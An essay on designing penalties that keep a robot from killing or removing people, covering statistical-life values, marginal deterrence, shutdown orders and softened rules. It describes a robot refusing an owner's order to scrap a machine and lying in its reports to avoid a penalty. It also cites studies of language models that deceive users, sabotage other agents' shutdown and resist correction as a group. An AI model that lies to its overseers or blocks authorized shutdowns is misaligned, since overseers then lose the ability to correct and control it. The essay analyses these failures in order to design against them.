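The robot drives if the penalty for a death is a million, but stays in the depot if it is a billion. If the penalty is infinite, the robot avoids any action that carries a risk of death, so it hardly moves. If staying idle could also kill someone, every option has an infinite expected penalty, as in the case of Kolobov and colleagues' climbers.

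A high charge also makes the robot injure people to avoid small risks to their lives. Suppose it has to carry Bo downstairs. If it holds him loosely, he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling and dying. If it holds him tightly, it breaks his wrist. At a charge of a million, the expected penalty is 10 for the loose grip and 6 for the tight one, so the robot breaks his wrist.

Governments face the same problem when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. They use a finite number, the value of a statistical life, based on what people will give up to reduce small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to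 prevent one death on average. At that rate, the risk from the robot's delivery would be valued at about 14 cents.

Like D, such a figure can be the same for every victim. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a rule that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the rule in February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

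The department's figure is a defensible charge for accidental risks but a terrible one for deliberate killing. At that charge, a robot that maximized dollars would kill Bo for a task worth $15 million. A designer can instead apply the finite charge only to accidental risks and forbid any plan that relies on someone's removal.

A finite penalty for each death covers the risk of every trip. At a million per death, a fleet that made 100 million deliveries a year and killed about one person a year would incur a penalty of about a million a year. Ignoring every risk below a threshold, such as one in a million, would be simpler, but the same fleet would incur no penalty because no single trip reaches the threshold.

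### After the first death

Once Bo's death is certain, the worst-harm rule may give the robot no reason to treat him well. Suppose the robot has given him a poison with no antidote that takes five steps to kill him. If the penalty applies only at the end of the task, his contribution will be D whatever happens in the meantime, so torturing him adds nothing to the penalty. Economists who study crime discuss a similar problem under the name "marginal deterrence". If robbery and murder carry the same sentence, a robber has less reason to leave a witness alive.

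The designer can fix this by penalizing each harm when the robot causes it. If torture lowers Bo from 1 to −2 a step, the loss is 3 per step, or about 12.3 over the five steps with discounting. Killing him adds D, so the total for torturing and killing him is greater than D. This is compatible with the rule as long as killing him is still worse than leaving him alive in whatever state he is in. The problem returns if the designer caps Bo's total loss at D.

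A similar gap opens between victims if the penalty looks only at the worst-off bystander. Suppose Ana, Bo and Cy start at 10, and death has an imputed value of −20, the lowest living value:

| Outcome | Ana | Bo | Cy | Fall in the minimum | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo dies | 10 | −20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Bo dies and the robot crushes Ana's spine | −15 | −20 | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| All three die | −20 | −20 | −20 | 30 | 90 |

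After the first death, the minimum can't fall further, so the robot can kill the other two without adding to its penalty. An infinite penalty has the same defect, because three infinite penalties add up to no more than one. A designer could break ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, which would rank one death as better than three. But this only ranks outcomes, and the penalty has to be a number that can be subtracted from the task reward, so it is easier to add a finite D for each removal.

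### Orders to shut a machine down

Suppose the designer also counts the permanent shutdown of another machine as a removal, and Cy is responsible for the robot vacuum cleaner. With either inaction baseline, the robot has no reason to stop Cy from scrapping the vacuum himself. But if Cy orders the robot to scrap it, the robot refuses, because the vacuum would have kept running had the robot stayed idle, so obeying incurs D.

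Cy may ask only for a report on whether the vacuum still works, and plan to scrap it if it doesn't. A program that simulates Cy's reaction then penalizes the robot for an honest report but not for a false one. With D at 1,000,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance that an honest report gets the vacuum scrapped adds an expected penalty of 100. The robot would lie unless telling the truth was worth more than that.

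Language models have acted to protect other models without any such penalty in their reward. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested did this, although nobody told them to. Some misled their users, and some interfered with the shutdown. They protected cooperative models more, but also protected models they recognized as uncooperative.

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford found similar behavior across 17 models, as etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports. The models interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, even though the shutdown wouldn't have stopped them from finishing any assigned task. They interfered more often when the shutdown seemed final than when it seemed routine, and still did so in some runs when explicitly forbidden, though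 less often.

A penalty on lost futures would also treat final shutdowns as worse than routine ones, but that similarity doesn't show that the models calculate such a penalty. Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) gives several possible explanations for the peer-preservation results, including role-playing, patterns in the training data, a concept of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real motive to preserve other models. Of these, the overly broad concept of harm would be closest to the worst-harm rule. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes the sceptical responses that the models may be imitating human social behavior and that the study anthropomorphizes them.

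The behavior may not be limited to protecting machines. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human and the machine to a similar extent. The paper raises the question of whether models attribute too much moral standing to other agents.

Counting removal as the worst possible harm conflicts with oversight. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) note in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that earlier work on AI welfare lists monitoring, modification and shutdown as possible harms to AI systems, and that people use the same measures to keep those systems under control. An agent that counts these measures as harms may therefore have a motive to shield other agents from them. Cassel and colleagues add that nobody has yet established a link between concern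 for other models' welfare and collusion in current models.

One remedy is to apply D only to irreversible shutdowns, so that pausing the vacuum doesn't count as a removal. Deletion is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes reviving something still viable from restoring life to something that had lost it. Reinstalling the vacuum's software after Cy deletes it is closer to restoring life, so the robot would still resist the deletion.

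People sometimes need to delete a dangerous system permanently, so the designer also has to exempt authorized shutdowns from the penalty. If machines have interests, the penalty won't protect those interests in an authorized shutdown. People would have to consider them before ordering one, because an acting agent that defended other machines could block a necessary shutdown as easily as a cruel one.

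### Softer versions of the rule

A designer can soften the rule with a high finite penalty, an exemption for valid consent, or a requirement that the robot ask people before it removes anyone. The table applies each option to the cases above. In the second column, the penalty is also finite, and in the third, the robot does what the responsible person decides.

| Case | High finite charge | Exemption for consent | Deferral to people |
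|---|---|---|---|
| Bo asks to have his ventilator switched off | Refuses | Switches it off | Asks his doctor to confirm |
| Bo is in torment and can't communicate | Leaves him alive | Leaves him alive | Asks his doctor or family |
| Delivery with a tiny risk of death | Drives if it is worth the charge | The same, as pedestrians haven't consented | Needs a general permission, or asks before every trip |
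| Cy orders the vacuum scrapped | Refuses | Refuses, unless the order counts as consent | Obeys |
| How the robot could exploit the rule | Kills when the task is worth more than D | Pressures people into consenting | Misinforms whoever decides |

None of the three options in the table handles every case, but they can be combined. A finite penalty suits accidental risks, where asking every time would be impractical. Deliberate removals are rarer, so the robot can ask first and wait for an answer.

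An uncertain robot has some reason to ask anyway. Suppose it is 90% sure that Bo wants the ventilator off, and that switching it off is worth 5 if he does and −30 if he doesn't. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5. Asking first and doing what he says is worth 4.5, minus the loss from the delay, so the robot asks if that loss is less than 3. At 99.9% certainty, the advantage of asking shrinks to 0.03, and almost any delay outweighs it. A robot with a penalty of a million and no exemption has no reason to ask, because no answer would change the penalty.

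The designer therefore can't rely on the robot's uncertainty, and telling it to defer isn't enough either. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an instruction is only one consideration a model weighs, and cites experiments in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If deferral is worth 100 in the robot's reward and D is a million, D determines what the robot does. A shield that blocks any deliberate removal until a person approves it would not depend on that comparison.

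The requirement has to cover orders about other machines as well as orders about the robot itself. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* shows that agents that each accept human correction on their own can resist it as a group. For example, two robots might each accept their own shutdown but count the other's as the worst possible harm. Cy could then switch off either robot by asking it directly, but not by asking the other one to do it.
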